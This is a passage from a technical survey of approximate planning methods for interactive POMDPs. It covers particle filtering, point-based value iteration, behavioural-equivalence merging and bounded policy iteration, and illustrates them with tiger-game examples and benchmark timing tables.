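Single-agent planners had used the same idea earlier. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) covers a 1999 method that samples observations down to a fixed depth, but describes the number of samples required as infeasible under realistic time limits. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022) proves that single-agent planning on sets of particles can be near-optimal regardless of the number of states and observations, but the guarantee is highly sensitive to the horizon.

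*Towards Applying Interactive POMDPs to Real-World Adversary Modeling* (Ng, Meyers and colleagues, 2010) applied both the filter and observation sampling to money laundering. The launderers move their money through 11 kinds of location, from a "dirty pot" to a "clean pot", while the police place sensors and try to confiscate the money. The problem was nearly 20 times as large as the drone problem, measured by the product of the numbers of states, joint actions and joint observations. It was still a drastic simplification, because all the money is in one place at any given time.

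To solve it, Ng and colleagues also had to sample observations inside the opponent's planning tree and limit how far ahead the opponent looked. With five particles, on a computer with two 2.93 GHz quad-core Xeons and 16 GB of memory, planning took 31 seconds for two steps, 16 minutes for three and 4.6 hours for four. Five steps took more than the 24 hours allowed. Doubling the number of particles roughly doubled these times, but each additional step multiplied them by 18 to 30.

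Raising the number of particles from 10 to 25 also made no noticeable difference to the quality of the plans. In most of the experiments, nearly all the particles in the police's beliefs agreed, and the police kept placing the same sensor. The police gained the advantage only when both sides assumed their opponent looked just one step ahead.

Hoang and Low later wrote that the interactive particle filter fails to address the curse of history, and that it is unclear how planners that work from selected beliefs could use particles. That is accurate for the filter itself, but their summary omits observation sampling. Sampling observations reduces the factor by which the planning problem grows at each step, though the growth remains exponential. It therefore eases the curse when there are many observations and some are much more likely than others. It does not reduce the number of actions; Doshi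 and Gmytrasiewicz also consider sampling those, but warn that the planner might then miss a critical one.

### Fewer particles at deeper levels

With $N$ particles in every set, a level-$l$ belief contains $N^l$ particles at the bottom, so the curse of nested reasoning remains. Shrinking the sets by a factor $r$ at each level, as Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz suggest, keeps the total small only if particles share their sets. In the 2009 filter every particle has its own set, and $L$ levels contain

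$$N^L\, r^{L(L-1)/2}$$

particles at the bottom. With $N = 100$ and $r = 0.5$, this number keeps rising until the seventh level, where it reaches about 48 million. It stops rising there because the next sets would have less than one particle each. Long before that, the deepest sets are too small to represent a belief.

In *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) study averages in which each sample depends on another average that is also estimated by sampling. They show that if the outer quantity depends non-linearly on the inner one, increasing the outer sample size generally cannot remove all the error unless the inner sample sizes grow too. In an I-POMDP planner, a million particles at the top would therefore not make up for having only ten in each of $j$'s beliefs.

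Their error bound partly supports using smaller sets at deeper levels. It weights the sampling error at each level in proportion to how sensitive the levels above are to it. If that sensitivity is weak at every level, errors deep in the nesting shrink as they pass upward, and smaller sets are enough.

Keeping a constant ratio between levels is still a poor way to add particles. When the dependence between levels is smooth, the best arrangement makes every inner set about as large as the square root of the outermost one, according to *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (2018). With 10,000 particles at the top, that would mean about 100 at every level below. The table shows the factor by which a program's total number of samples must grow to make its typical error ten times smaller, calculated from the two convergence rates.

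| Levels of sampling | Square-root split | Constant ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

An I-POMDP may do worse than either column, because $j$'s choice of action jumps, rather than changing smoothly, when $j$'s belief crosses a threshold. Rainforth and colleagues prove a weaker result that permits jumps, provided the average error they cause shrinks to zero as the inner sets grow. This condition should hold if $j$'s belief seldom lies exactly on a threshold, but the result does not establish how fast the estimate improves.

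Sharing the inner sets of particles would remove this multiplication. Rainforth and colleagues show that if the outer variable can take only a limited number of values, a program can make one inner estimate for each value and reuse it, and the error then falls as fast as it does without nesting. An I-POMDP would need a fixed list of models of $j$, with one set of particles for each. The 2009 filter resamples every set separately, so even identical copies soon differ, and the program has to solve the models in each set again.

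## Interactive point-based value iteration: planning at selected beliefs

The interactive particle filter reduces the memory needed to store each belief, but the number of beliefs still grows with every step. Interactive point-based value iteration (I-PBVI) instead plans for only a limited number of $i$'s beliefs. It extends point-based value iteration, which had already worked well for single agents.

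### One vector for each chosen belief

An exact POMDP solver finds the best plan for every belief. Point-based value iteration finds plans only for a finite set of beliefs, $B$, and keeps one alpha vector for each. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011; first published in a journal in 2006), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, describe its central step, the backup, which turns plans for $t-1$ steps into plans for $t$ steps. For every action $a$, observation $o$ and old vector $\alpha$, the program computes

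$$g^{\alpha}_{a,o}(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, O(s',a,o)\, \alpha(s')$$

This is what the old plan adds to the value of state $s$ if the agent takes action $a$ and continues with that plan after observing $o$. At each belief $b$ in $B$, the program picks the best old plan for each observation and adds up the results:

$$\alpha_{a,b}(s) = R(s,a) + \sum_{o} g^{*}_{a,o}(s), \qquad g^{*}_{a,o} = \arg\max_{g^{\alpha}_{a,o}} \sum_{s} b(s)\, g^{\alpha}_{a,o}(s)$$

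It then keeps the vector for whichever action has the highest value at $b$.

An exact solver has to consider every way of assigning old plans to observations, because different beliefs favour different assignments. At a single belief, the best plan after one observation does not depend on the plan chosen for another, so the program can choose them one at a time. With $|\Gamma|$ old vectors, a full backup takes time proportional to

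$$|S|^2|A||\Omega||\Gamma| + |S||A||\Omega||\Gamma||B|$$

and produces at most $|B|$ vectors, so later backups do not become more expensive. An agent whose belief is not in $B$ can still use the solution by following whichever stored plan has the highest value at its belief.

The quality of the plan depends heavily on which beliefs are chosen. In the lone agent's tiger game, suppose $B$ contains 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. With one step left, listening is best at all three, so the program keeps only the vector for listening. With two steps left, the best plan it finds at 0.85 is to listen twice, which is worth −2. The optimal plan, worth 3.72, is to listen and then open the right door after another left growl. The program misses this plan because that growl would raise the belief to 0.97, which is not in $B$. If $B$ also contains 0.03 and 0.97, the program finds three of the five vectors in the exact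 two-step solution. The other two are useful only when the agent is more than 98% sure where the tiger is, and leaving them out lowers the value by at most 1.65.

Pineau and colleagues prove a limit on the error. Let $\delta_B$ be the largest distance from any belief to the nearest one in $B$, where the distance is the sum of the differences in probability over all states. The error is then at most

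$$\frac{(R_{max}-R_{min})\,\delta_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For the five beliefs above and a discount factor of 0.9, $\delta_B$ is 0.35 and the limit is 3,850. This limit guarantees nothing because the best and worst possible totals differ by only 1,100. Reducing it to 10 would take about 1,100 evenly spaced beliefs. The formula is more useful for choosing which beliefs to add, since it favors those far from the ones already chosen. It also holds if $\delta_B$ covers only the beliefs the agent can reach from its starting belief.

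Pineau and colleagues tested different rules for choosing which beliefs to add to $B$. One rule simulates a step from each belief in $B$ with every action and keeps the new belief farthest from the set. The rule that worked best in their tests estimates the worst error that leaving out each candidate could cause, weighted by the probability of reaching that candidate. The program alternates between adding beliefs and backing up, so the user can stop it at any time and take the best plans found so far.

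The method solved problems with about 1,000 states, ten times as many as traditional techniques could handle, sometimes using fewer beliefs than states. Pineau and colleagues noted that it targets the curse of history but remains vulnerable to the curse of dimensionality. Later solvers, such as SARSOP, have refined the method. SARSOP also maintains an upper bound on the value, and its solution is optimal once the upper and lower bounds meet, as *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) explains.

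### A finite list of models

In an I-POMDP, an alpha vector would need a value for each of infinitely many interactive states. *Generalized Point Based Value Iteration for Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Perez, 2008) and *Anytime Point Based Approximations for Interactive POMDPs* (Perez Barrenechea, 2007), a master's thesis on the same method, avoid this by restricting the planner to a finite list of models of $j$. Perez Barrenechea also considered describing $j$'s possible beliefs with mixtures of bell curves, but at level 2 these have the same difficulty as polynomials of any degree.

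A level-1 planner with a horizon of $H$ steps works as follows:

1. Choose a finite set $\tilde\Theta_j$ of models that $j$ might have at the start.
2. Update the belief in each model for every action and observation of $j$, and repeat this up to $H$ times. The result is the reachable set, $\text{Reach}(\tilde\Theta_j, H)$.
3. Solve $j$'s planning problem by ordinary point-based value iteration, which gives a predicted action for every model in the set.
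4. Choose a set of beliefs for $i$, each of them a distribution over $\widetilde{IS} = S \times \text{Reach}(\tilde\Theta_j, H)$.
5. Back up $H$ times, adding new beliefs for $i$ along the way.

A level-2 planner replaces step 3 with the whole procedure, carried out for $j$ at level 1.

The backup has the same form as before, but the program must now predict $j$'s action and follow $j$'s change of belief:

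$$g^{\alpha}_{a_i,o_i}(s,\theta_j) = \gamma \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j) \sum_{s'} T_i(s,a_i,a_j,s')\, O_i(s',a_i,a_j,o_i) \sum_{o_j} O_j(s',a_i,a_j,o_j)\, \alpha(s',\theta_j')$$

Here $\theta_j'$ is the model that $\theta_j$ becomes after $j$ takes action $a_j$ and observes $o_j$. The immediate reward is $\sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j) R_i(s,a_i,a_j)$. With $N$ beliefs for $i$ and at most $N$ old vectors, these formulas imply a cost per backup proportional to

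$$N\,|A_i||\Omega_i|\,|\widetilde{IS}|\,\big(|S||A_j||\Omega_j| + N\big)$$

In the two-agent tiger game, agent $i$ has three actions and six observations. An exact backup could generate 3 million candidate vectors from 10 old ones. The point-based backup computes 180 intermediate vectors and keeps at most 10 new ones.

Once the program has solved $j$'s models, the remaining problem is in effect a POMDP whose states are the listed pairs of a physical state and a model. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz had considered this conversion to a POMDP problematic. I-PBVI does it by solving $j$'s models first and leaving out most of the infinite space of beliefs.

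### How history returns as dimensionality

In the exact planning tree for the tiger game, each extra step multiplied the number of probabilities by 18 for $i$'s own actions and observations, and by another 6 for what $j$ might observe. I-PBVI removes the factor of 18 because it keeps $N$ vectors however far ahead it plans. The number of $j$'s models still grows, by a factor of up to 18 per step instead of 6, because the reachable set allows for all three of $j$'s actions. Each of $j$'s possible histories adds entries to every vector and belief of $i$.

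The table shows the effect in the tiger game when $j$ has five possible starting models. The last column assumes the program stores all 180 intermediate vectors at once, at eight bytes per number.

| Steps planned | Interactive states | Memory for the intermediate vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,430 | 5 MB |
| 3 | 61,750 | 89 MB |
| 4 | 1,111,510 | 1.6 GB |
| 5 | 20,007,190 | 29 GB |

Many of these models are duplicates, because the 18 branches from each belief of a level-0 $j$ lead to only three different beliefs. Merging the duplicates would slow the growth to roughly a doubling at each step. In the larger games that Hoang and Low used, however, the number of interactive states matches the number obtained by counting every branch as a separate model.

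Perez Barrenechea acknowledged that the method reaches a limit as the horizon grows, and thought this was probably because the number of interactive states grows. The program gave every vector an entry for every model reachable at any step. Perez Barrenechea suggested including only the models reachable at that vector's step, but did not expect this to extend the horizon much. In the tiger game without merging, the last step accounts for 94% of the models.

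The method is more effective against the curse of nested reasoning. All models of $j$ with the same frame can share one set of vectors, so Perez Barrenechea calculates that a level-$l$ planner needs at most $N(l+1)$ vectors. The lists of models are shared too. If each level has $M$ reachable models, storing the beliefs in those models takes up to $|S|M^2$ numbers for each level above 0, so each further level adds to the storage rather than multiplying it.

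Even so, the first such addition is large. With five starting models and three steps, $M$ is 30,875 in the tiger game, and a level-2 planner would have to store up to 1.9 billion numbers for $j$'s level-1 beliefs. Hoang and Low say that I-PBVI does not explicitly account for nested reasoning. This fairly describes its aims, but sharing does keep the number of problems to solve from multiplying at each level.

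I-PBVI also has two sources of error that the particle filter lacks. First, a plan that is best at the chosen beliefs may be poor at others, and a handful of beliefs covers very little of a space with thousands of dimensions. Second, I-PBVI solves $j$'s problem only approximately. If the program solved $j$'s models with only the beliefs 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85, it would predict that $j$ never opens a door.

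### Tests

Perez Barrenechea tested I-PBVI in 2007 on a dual-processor 3.4 GHz Xeon machine with 4 GB of memory, starting with five beliefs for $j$ and ten for $i$. In the tiger and machine-maintenance problems, I-PBVI took less time than the interactive particle filter to reach the same average reward, at both level 1 and level 2. At level 1, adding the beliefs with the largest estimated errors worked better than adding beliefs from random simulations. The difference was less clear at level 2, because estimating the errors took more time.

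The comparison favours I-PBVI because Perez Barrenechea ran the particle filter once for each of $i$'s starting beliefs and counted the total time. The filter needed separate runs because it plans from a single starting belief, whereas I-PBVI produces plans for any belief over its list. An agent that knows its own starting belief would need only one run of the filter, so I-PBVI's advantage would be smaller.

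The largest test used a version of the drone problem on a four-by-four grid, in which the drone can fly to any sector in one step. This version has 32 physical states and 68 combinations of the drone's actions and observations. The particle filter could not plan more than three steps ahead. I-PBVI planned further, but the thesis does not give the number of steps.

Sonu and Doshi (2012), in *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs*, list these results for I-PBVI:

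| Problem | Level | Time | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 2,000 s | 5.34 |
| Tiger | 2 | 696 s | 3.15 |
| Maintenance | 1 | 815 s | 4.86 |
| Maintenance | 2 | 431 s | 3.27 |

The level-2 runs took less time but got lower rewards, probably because they planned fewer steps ahead. Sonu and Doshi report no I-PBVI results for levels 3 and 4, or for their larger drone and money-laundering problems, and suggest the method could not scale to them.

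Hoang and Low tested I-PBVI at level 1 in 2013 to compare it with a simpler model of their own, using a server with two 2.2 GHz quad-core Xeons. In their 10-state games, a two-step plan took 177 seconds when each agent had 8 observations and 815 seconds when each had 10. The three-step runs failed after 10 hours because they ran out of memory. In a game with 100 states and 20 observations, I-PBVI did not finish a two-step plan within 12 hours.

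### When the list leaves out the true model

A planner with a finite list gives zero probability to every other model. Perez Barrenechea therefore imposes the absolute continuity condition: any sequence of observations that could really occur must have a positive probability under $i$'s starting belief. Formally, let $\rho_0$ be the distribution over sequences of observations given the agents' true models, and $\rho_b$ the distribution that $i$ predicts. The condition is that

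$$\rho_b(E) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \rho_0(E) = 0$$

for every set of sequences $E$. Putting $j$'s true starting model on the list, with a positive probability, is enough to satisfy it. This is the same requirement as a grain of truth.

Suppose that creaks in the tiger game were perfectly reliable, and that every model on $i$'s list predicted that $j$ would listen. If $j$ then opened a door, $i$ would hear a creak that it had assigned probability zero. Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so $i$ would have no updated belief.

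In the actual game creaks are unreliable, so every observation has a positive probability whatever $j$ does, and the condition holds for any list. Leaving out the true model can still lead $i$ to a bad decision. Suppose $i$ has heard one growl from the left and believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. The only starting belief on its list for $j$ is 0.5, so it is sure that $j$ will listen again. But $j$ began the game almost certain of the tiger's position and now opens a door, which moves the tiger to a random side. Agent $i$ hears a creak and another left growl. It dismisses the creak as a false signal, raises its belief to 0.97 and opens the right door, expecting a reward of 6.7. Only the last growl is evidence of where the tiger is now, so the correct belief is 0.85 and the expected reward is −6.5.

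Hoang and Low tried leaving $j$'s true starting belief off the list. After a few steps, $i$'s belief disappeared and its rewards became negative. They explain that probability moves to models that are not on the list. This cannot be the full explanation, because the list includes every model that its starting models can become within the planning horizon, so $i$'s belief stays on the list for that many steps whatever the real $j$ believes. The belief could have vanished because the game continued beyond the horizon (the games lasted 40 steps, and the planner looked two steps ahead) or because $i$ observed something that was impossible under every listed model.

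A list of $j$'s possible initial beliefs that is long enough to be safe is too long to use in practice. In the 10-state game, there are 92,378 beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of 0.1. Starting with all of them would produce about 555 million interactive states for a two-step plan, compared with 66,110 in Hoang and Low's tests. To use a short list, the planner must know accurately what $j$ believes at the start, which is unlikely when $j$ is a person. Hoang and Low made sure the true belief was on the list in their main experiments, and say that the earlier benchmark tests also assumed this knowledge. The published results therefore show how I-PBVI performs in a favourable case. Perez Barrenechea left the effect of a missing model to later work.

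### Why particles and alpha vectors do not fit together

Particle filtering limits the size of a belief, and point-based planning limits the number of plans. An obvious way to combine them is to represent each of $i$'s chosen beliefs by a set of particles and run the backup on those sets.

An alpha vector lists one value for each interactive state in a fixed set, so every belief that uses it must refer to that same set. This is an obstacle when beliefs are represented by particles. Suppose $i$ considers all of $j$'s beliefs equally likely. The particles for one of $i$'s chosen beliefs might include the tiger on the left with $j$'s belief at 0.312, while those for another might include the tiger on the left with $j$'s belief at 0.774. A vector computed for the first set has no entries for the second, so the program cannot calculate the plan's value there. The same problem arises within a single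 backup, because after a growl the filter moves $j$'s belief from 0.312 to a new number, for which the old vectors are unlikely to have an entry. A single-agent tiger problem avoids this difficulty because every particle is either "left" or "right".

If the planner gave all its beliefs one common set of particles, $j$'s updates would lead to models outside the set. Adding those models would produce the reachable set again, which grows exponentially. Rounding them to the nearest model in the set would keep the set fixed but introduce an error at every step, and keeping the errors small would require a very large set in a game with many physical states.

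Perez Barrenechea hoped for an algorithm that would combine the strengths of the two methods and, more modestly, proposed solving $j$'s problem once with I-PBVI and using the result to predict $j$'s actions inside the particle filter. The filter would then not have to solve a model for every particle, but $i$'s own planning tree would still grow exponentially. In 2013 Hoang and Low wrote that it was not known whether any method using interactive beliefs could overcome the curses of dimensionality and history together.

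Planning with continuous states, such as a robot's exact position, raises a similar problem because no finite list covers every state. *Point-Based Value Iteration for Continuous POMDPs* (Porta, Vlassis and colleagues, 2006) extended point-based planning to continuous states. One option is to replace the vector with a function that has a value at every state. For an I-POMDP, the function would have to cover every belief $j$ could hold. It would also jump wherever $j$'s action changes, as the value of $i$'s two-step plan did in the earlier example, and smooth functions fit such jumps poorly.

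Another option is to store the plan itself and estimate its value by simulation when needed. An alpha vector lists a plan's expected reward from each state, and a program can estimate that reward for any particle by simulating the plan many times. To back up at one of $i$'s beliefs, the program would simulate each action from the particles, group the results by what $i$ observed, and try every old plan on each group. The new plan would be the best action, followed by the best old plan for each observation. Different beliefs would not need to share particles, and the program would generate $j$'s models only as the simulations reached them.

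At level 1 this repair looks practical for I-POMDPs, because each simulated $j$ has an exact belief and a stored solution of $j$'s POMDP gives its action immediately. The main new drawback is sampling error. At a belief of 0.97, for instance, 1,000 simulations would estimate the value of opening the right door with a typical error of about 0.6. Tree search also relies on simulation, but it plans only from the agent's current belief.

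At level 2, $j$'s belief is also a set of particles, so predicting one of $j$'s actions would require simulating $j$'s plans inside the simulation of $i$'s. If $j$ has 10 stored plans and the program tries each one 1,000 times, every simulated step for $i$ requires 10,000 inner simulations. The repair could ease both the curse of dimensionality and the curse of history, but each further level of nesting would multiply the work.

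## Merging equivalent models and fixing the size of the policy

I-PBVI keeps a separate entry for every belief that $j$ could reach, even when many of them lead $j$ to act the same way. Agent $i$ usually needs a model of $j$ only to predict $j$'s actions, so models that predict the same actions can share an entry.

### Behavioural equivalence

Two models of $j$ are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same solution, meaning the same best action now and after every sequence of observations that $j$ might receive. Researchers first used this idea to solve I-POMDPs in 2006. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) develops it for a graphical version of the I-POMDP, which splits the state into variables and shows how they depend on one another.

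In the tiger game with one step left, the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 divide $j$'s beliefs into three classes, according to whether $j$ opens the left door, listens or opens the right door. Agent $i$ can therefore replace its two density curves over $j$'s belief with three probabilities for each position of the tiger, or six in all.

With two steps left, a level-0 $j$ that expects $i$ to open a door with probability 0.2 has five classes:

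| $j$'s belief that the tiger is on the left | $j$'s plan |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.045 | Open left, then listen |
| 0.045 to 0.36 | Listen, then open left after a right growl, otherwise listen |
| 0.36 to 0.64 | Listen twice |
| 0.64 to 0.955 | Listen, then open right after a left growl, otherwise listen |
| 0.955 to 1 | Open right, then listen |

If $i$ starts with 50 models of $j$, merging leaves at most five. At the next step, the 50 models could become 300 without merging, because $j$ has six possible observations. With merging, at most three remain, because $j$ has one step left by then.

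Merging the models in a class loses nothing, because they also prescribe the same actions after each later observation. Every $j$ with a belief between 0.64 and 0.955 opens the right door after a left growl and listens after a right growl, so $i$ doesn't need to know which of these beliefs $j$ held. Zeng and Doshi prove that $i$'s solution stays the same if one representative of each class receives the total probability of the models it replaces. The result would not hold for a planner whose reward depends directly on what $j$ believes, such as the teaching program mentioned earlier.

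The gain is larger at higher levels. A level-1 $j$ with one step left still has only three possible actions, so a level-2 $i$ could assign probabilities to those actions instead of keeping a distribution over curves of any shape. Longer plans allow more classes, but the number is finite for any finite horizon.

### Finding the classes

To tell whether two models are equivalent, the program has to solve both and compare the solutions. This is the method's main weakness, since solving the models is a large part of the work that merging is supposed to save.

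Zeng and Doshi solve the initial models once and reuse the solutions. Each solution is a tree of actions and observations. The program merges identical branches from the bottom up into a graph, where each node has an action and each edge leads to the next node after an observation. The program then follows edges instead of solving new models. If an observation leads to a node that another model has already reached, the program adds the probability to that model instead of creating a new one.

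Building the graph can also take a lot of computation. In the worst case, the number of comparisons grows with the square of both the number of models and the number of final branches in each tree. In Zeng and Doshi's tiger game, $j$ can hear only two different growls, so a ten-step plan has 512 final branches, and 100 models could require 2.6 billion comparisons. With six possible observations, each plan would have about 10 million final branches. *Utilizing partial policies for identifying equivalence* therefore proposes comparing only the first part of each plan, together with the distance between the beliefs $j$ would hold at that point.

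Zeng and Doshi also avoid solving some of the initial models. The program solves $K$ of them, chosen at random, and reuses their solutions for any other models whose beliefs lie within $\varepsilon$ of a solved one. It then solves the rest. The method is exact when $\varepsilon = 0$, but a larger $\varepsilon$ can give a model the wrong solution if a threshold lies between its belief and that of the solved model. For example, suppose $j$ has one step left and the program has solved a model with a belief of 0.89. For a model with a belief of 0.91, the program may then predict that $j$ will listen, when $j$ would open the right door. Zeng and Doshi say that the effect of such errors on $i$'s reward is hard to determine.

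*Approximate Model Equivalence for Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Chandrasekaran, 2010) uses a looser test and prunes models that are approximately "subjectively equivalent", meaning that $i$ could barely distinguish them using its own observations.

### Grouping by the next action only

Action equivalence merges more models because it compares only $j$'s action in the current step. The number of classes never exceeds the number of $j$'s actions, so the tiger game has at most six interactive states at every step.

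Merging discards differences that matter later. Suppose $j$ has three steps left and a belief of 0.5. It listens, and its belief moves to 0.85 or 0.15. It will listen again in either case, so both models go into one class. After then hearing a left growl, $j$ should open the right door if its belief was 0.85 and listen if it was 0.15. Zeng and Doshi's method averages over the cases it can no longer separate, giving each action a probability of 0.5. If the tiger stays on the left throughout, $j$ will open the right door on the third step with probability 0.7225, but the merged model gives 0.425. The merged model also allows $j$ to open a door after hearing one growl from each side, which no $j$ that started at 0.5 would do.

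Zeng and Doshi timed these methods on the tiger game, using a dual-processor 2.0 GHz Xeon with 2 GB of memory. They adjusted the two approximate methods to give plans of similar quality.

| Level | Steps | No merging | Exact merging | Approximate merging | Action equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.8 s | 0.47 s | 0.13 s | 0.42 s |
| 1 | 8 | out of memory | 10.5 s | 1.3 s | 1.6 s |
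| 1 | 14 | out of memory | 2 h 4 min | 15 min 6 s | 15 min 15 s |
| 2 | 3 | 3 min 24 s | 11 s | 4.6 s | 3.1 s |
| 2 | 10 | out of memory | 2 h 48 min | 27 min 36 s | 16 min 54 s |

Action equivalence helps most at level 2, where each model of $j$ takes much longer to solve.

Merging relieves the part of the curse of dimensionality that comes from $j$'s models. It also eases the curse of nested reasoning by leaving fewer models at each level. The curse of history still applies to $i$'s own plans. Between 8 and 14 steps, each added step roughly tripled the time for exact merging.

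The method assumes that many models share a plan, but this is not always true. In a drone problem with 25 physical states, Zeng and Doshi started with 30 models of the fugitive and still had 16 after merging. They also assume that $i$ knows $j$'s frame.

### Treating the other agent as a finite-state machine

The graph of merged plans is a finite-state machine. Agent $i$ can use such a machine without knowing the beliefs or goals that produced it, so $i$ could also model $j$ directly as a machine, without modelling $j$'s beliefs. Alessandro Panella and Piotr Gmytrasiewicz took this approach, with $i$ inferring the machine from $j$'s behaviour.

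Suppose $i$ considers two machines equally likely in the tiger game. One always listens, and the other listens twice and then opens the left door. Both machines listen on the first two steps, so those steps don't help $i$ tell them apart. Suppose $i$ then listens on the third step and hears a creak from the left. That creak has probability 0.9 under the second machine and 0.05 under the first, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of the second machine from 0.5 to about 0.95.

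Inference is harder in practice because there are so many possible machines. With three actions and six observations, there are about 10 billion possible three-node machines, counting relabelled copies separately. A planner needs a prior that favours some machines over others, and enough evidence to distinguish them.

This approach removes the curse of nested reasoning, since a machine contains no beliefs about $i$ and $i$ does not have to solve $j$'s planning problem. It also limits dimensionality if a few small machines describe $j$ well, and it does not require $j$ to be rational.

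The drawback is that $i$ no longer reasons explicitly about why $j$ acts. For example, if the penalty for meeting the tiger falls from 100 to 10, an intentional model predicts at once that an undecided $j$ will open a door on its last step. A machine inferred from earlier games still predicts that $j$ will listen, and $i$ has to watch $j$ for longer to learn otherwise.

### Interactive bounded policy iteration

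A planner can also compute the machine by solving $j$'s problem, with a limit on the machine's size set in advance. Sonu and Doshi do this in interactive bounded policy iteration (I-BPI), which gives each agent at each level a controller, a finite-state machine that represents its policy. I-BPI assigns each of $j$'s possible beliefs to the controller node with the highest value at that belief. This resembles merging equivalent models, except that beliefs assigned to the same node may have different optimal plans.

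If $n_j$ is $j$'s current node, the probability of what happens next is

$$P(s',n_j',o_i \mid s,n_j,a_i,a_j) = T_i(s,a_i,a_j,s')\,O_i(s',a_i,a_j,o_i)\sum_{o_j} O_j(s',a_i,a_j,o_j)\Pr(n_j' \mid n_j,a_j,o_j)$$

Once $j$'s controller is fixed, as Sonu points out, $i$'s problem is an ordinary POMDP whose states are pairs of a physical state and a node. I-BPI does not fix it, however. It improves the controllers at all levels together:

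1. Give each level a controller with one node and a random action.
2. Starting at level 0, expand each controller once, so that it has at most one node for each action.
3. Again from level 0 upwards, evaluate each controller and try to replace one of its nodes with a better one. Each higher level uses the updated controller from the level below.
4. Repeat step 3 until no controller improves.
5. Add nodes where this could help the controllers improve further, starting at the lowest level, and return to step 3. Stop when no such addition helps.

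To evaluate a controller, the program solves a set of linear equations for the value of starting at each of $i$'s nodes:

$$V(s,n_j,n_i) = \sum_{a_i,a_j} \Pr(a_i \mid n_i)\Pr(a_j \mid n_j)\Big[R_i(s,a_i,a_j) + \gamma \sum_{s',n_j',o_i} P(s',n_j',o_i \mid s,n_j,a_i,a_j) \sum_{n_i'} \Pr(n_i' \mid n_i,a_i,o_i)\,V(s',n_j',n_i')\Big]$$

A money-laundering problem with 99 physical states, 5 nodes for $j$ and 23 for $i$ has 11,385 such equations.

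To improve a node, the algorithm solves a linear program. The solution gives the probabilities of actions and next nodes that maximize $\varepsilon$, the smallest increase in the node's value across all pairs of a physical state and a node of $j$. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the new node replaces the old one and the controller stays the same size.

### How the search gets stuck

Requiring an improvement in every state at once can stop the search too early, as in the single-agent tiger game with a discount factor of 0.9. If the random first action is to listen, the controller has three nodes after step 2, one that listens forever and two that open a door and then listen forever. Listening forever is worth −10 wherever the tiger is.

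The listening node could instead move to "open right" after a left growl. Its value would rise to about −1.6 if the tiger is on the left but fall to about −23.4 if it is on the right. Moving to "open left" after a right growl swaps these values, and an even mix of the two changes gives about −12.5 in both states. No replacement improves the node's value in both states, so the search stops at a local optimum, a solution that no single allowed change can improve. The agent never opens a door, although the best policy is worth about 8.5 when the tiger is equally likely to be on either side at the start.

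Step 5 gets around this by checking the beliefs the agent could reach next. From a belief of 0.5, one growl leads to 0.85 or 0.15. At 0.85 the agent would do better to listen, open the right door after another left growl, and return to the first node after a right growl. The program adds a node for this plan and another for its mirror image. The controller can now move from the first node to one of these after each growl, which improves the first node's value in both states. The resulting five-node controller follows the optimal policy, which is to wait until one side leads by two growls before opening a door.

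Adding nodes does not always work. Sonu and Doshi acknowledge that I-BPI may never reach the best policy and that the quality of its solution is unpredictable.

Improving the controllers at all levels in turn provides a usable plan much earlier than finishing $j$'s controller before starting on $i$'s. When the program finished $j$'s first in a level-4 tiger game, $i$'s controller did not begin to improve for more than 500 seconds. In Sonu's test, even one round of improvement to $j$'s controller raised the average reward of a level-1 planner in the tiger game from 4.99 to 7.14.

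### Results for bounded controllers

Sonu's 2015 thesis gives the most extensive results. Its tests ran on a 2.8 GHz Core 2 Duo machine with 4 GB of memory. Each simulated game lasted 20 steps, against the highest-level controller available for $j$.

| Problem | Physical states | Level | Nodes for $i$ | I-BPI time | I-BPI reward | I-PBVI reward (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 1 | 20 | 20 s | 10.96 | 8.81 (81 s) |
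| Tiger | 2 | 2 | 29 | 84 s | 12.95 | 6.50 (584 s) |
| Tiger | 2 | 3 | 41 | 758 s | 13.20 | none |
| Tiger | 2 | 4 | 43 | 1,944 s | 13.32 | none |
| Maintenance | 3 | 1 | 20 | 15 s | 20.22 | 18.71 (60 s) |
| Maintenance | 3 | 4 | 20 | 157 s | 21.36 | none |
| Money laundering | 99 | 1 | 23 | 3,275 s | 12.09 | 0.51 (4,462 s) |
| Money laundering | 99 | 2 | 42 | 4,463 s | 14.21 | none |
| Drone, 3 × 3 grid | 81 | 1 | 19 | 806 s | 13.33 | 13.33 (2,215 s) |
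| Drone, 3 × 3 grid | 81 | 2 | 17 | 1,548 s | 50 | none |
| Drone, 4 × 4 grid | 256 | 1 | 11 | 5,695 s | −15.25 | none |
| Drone, 4 × 4 grid | 256 | 2 | 15 | 9,308 s | 1.27 | none |

I-BPI was the first method to solve I-POMDPs at levels 3 and 4. When $j$ has a single known frame, each level adds one controller, so the work need not multiply from one level to the next. Results on the maintenance problem support this. Its controllers had 20 nodes at every level, and the times for levels 1 to 4 were 15, 39, 117 and 157 seconds. The times rose more steeply in the tiger game, where the controllers also grew.

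Part of I-BPI's advantage over I-PBVI comes from its compact description of $j$. Sonu gave I-PBVI a similar description, with nodes in place of the growing list of models. I-PBVI then averaged 8.81 in the level-1 tiger game after 81 seconds, compared with 5.34 after 2,000 seconds in Sonu and Doshi's 2012 results. Using I-BPI's controller for $j$ raised the average to 9.26. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to the horizon, since I-PBVI planned eight steps ahead for a 20-step game, while I-BPI's controllers have no fixed end.

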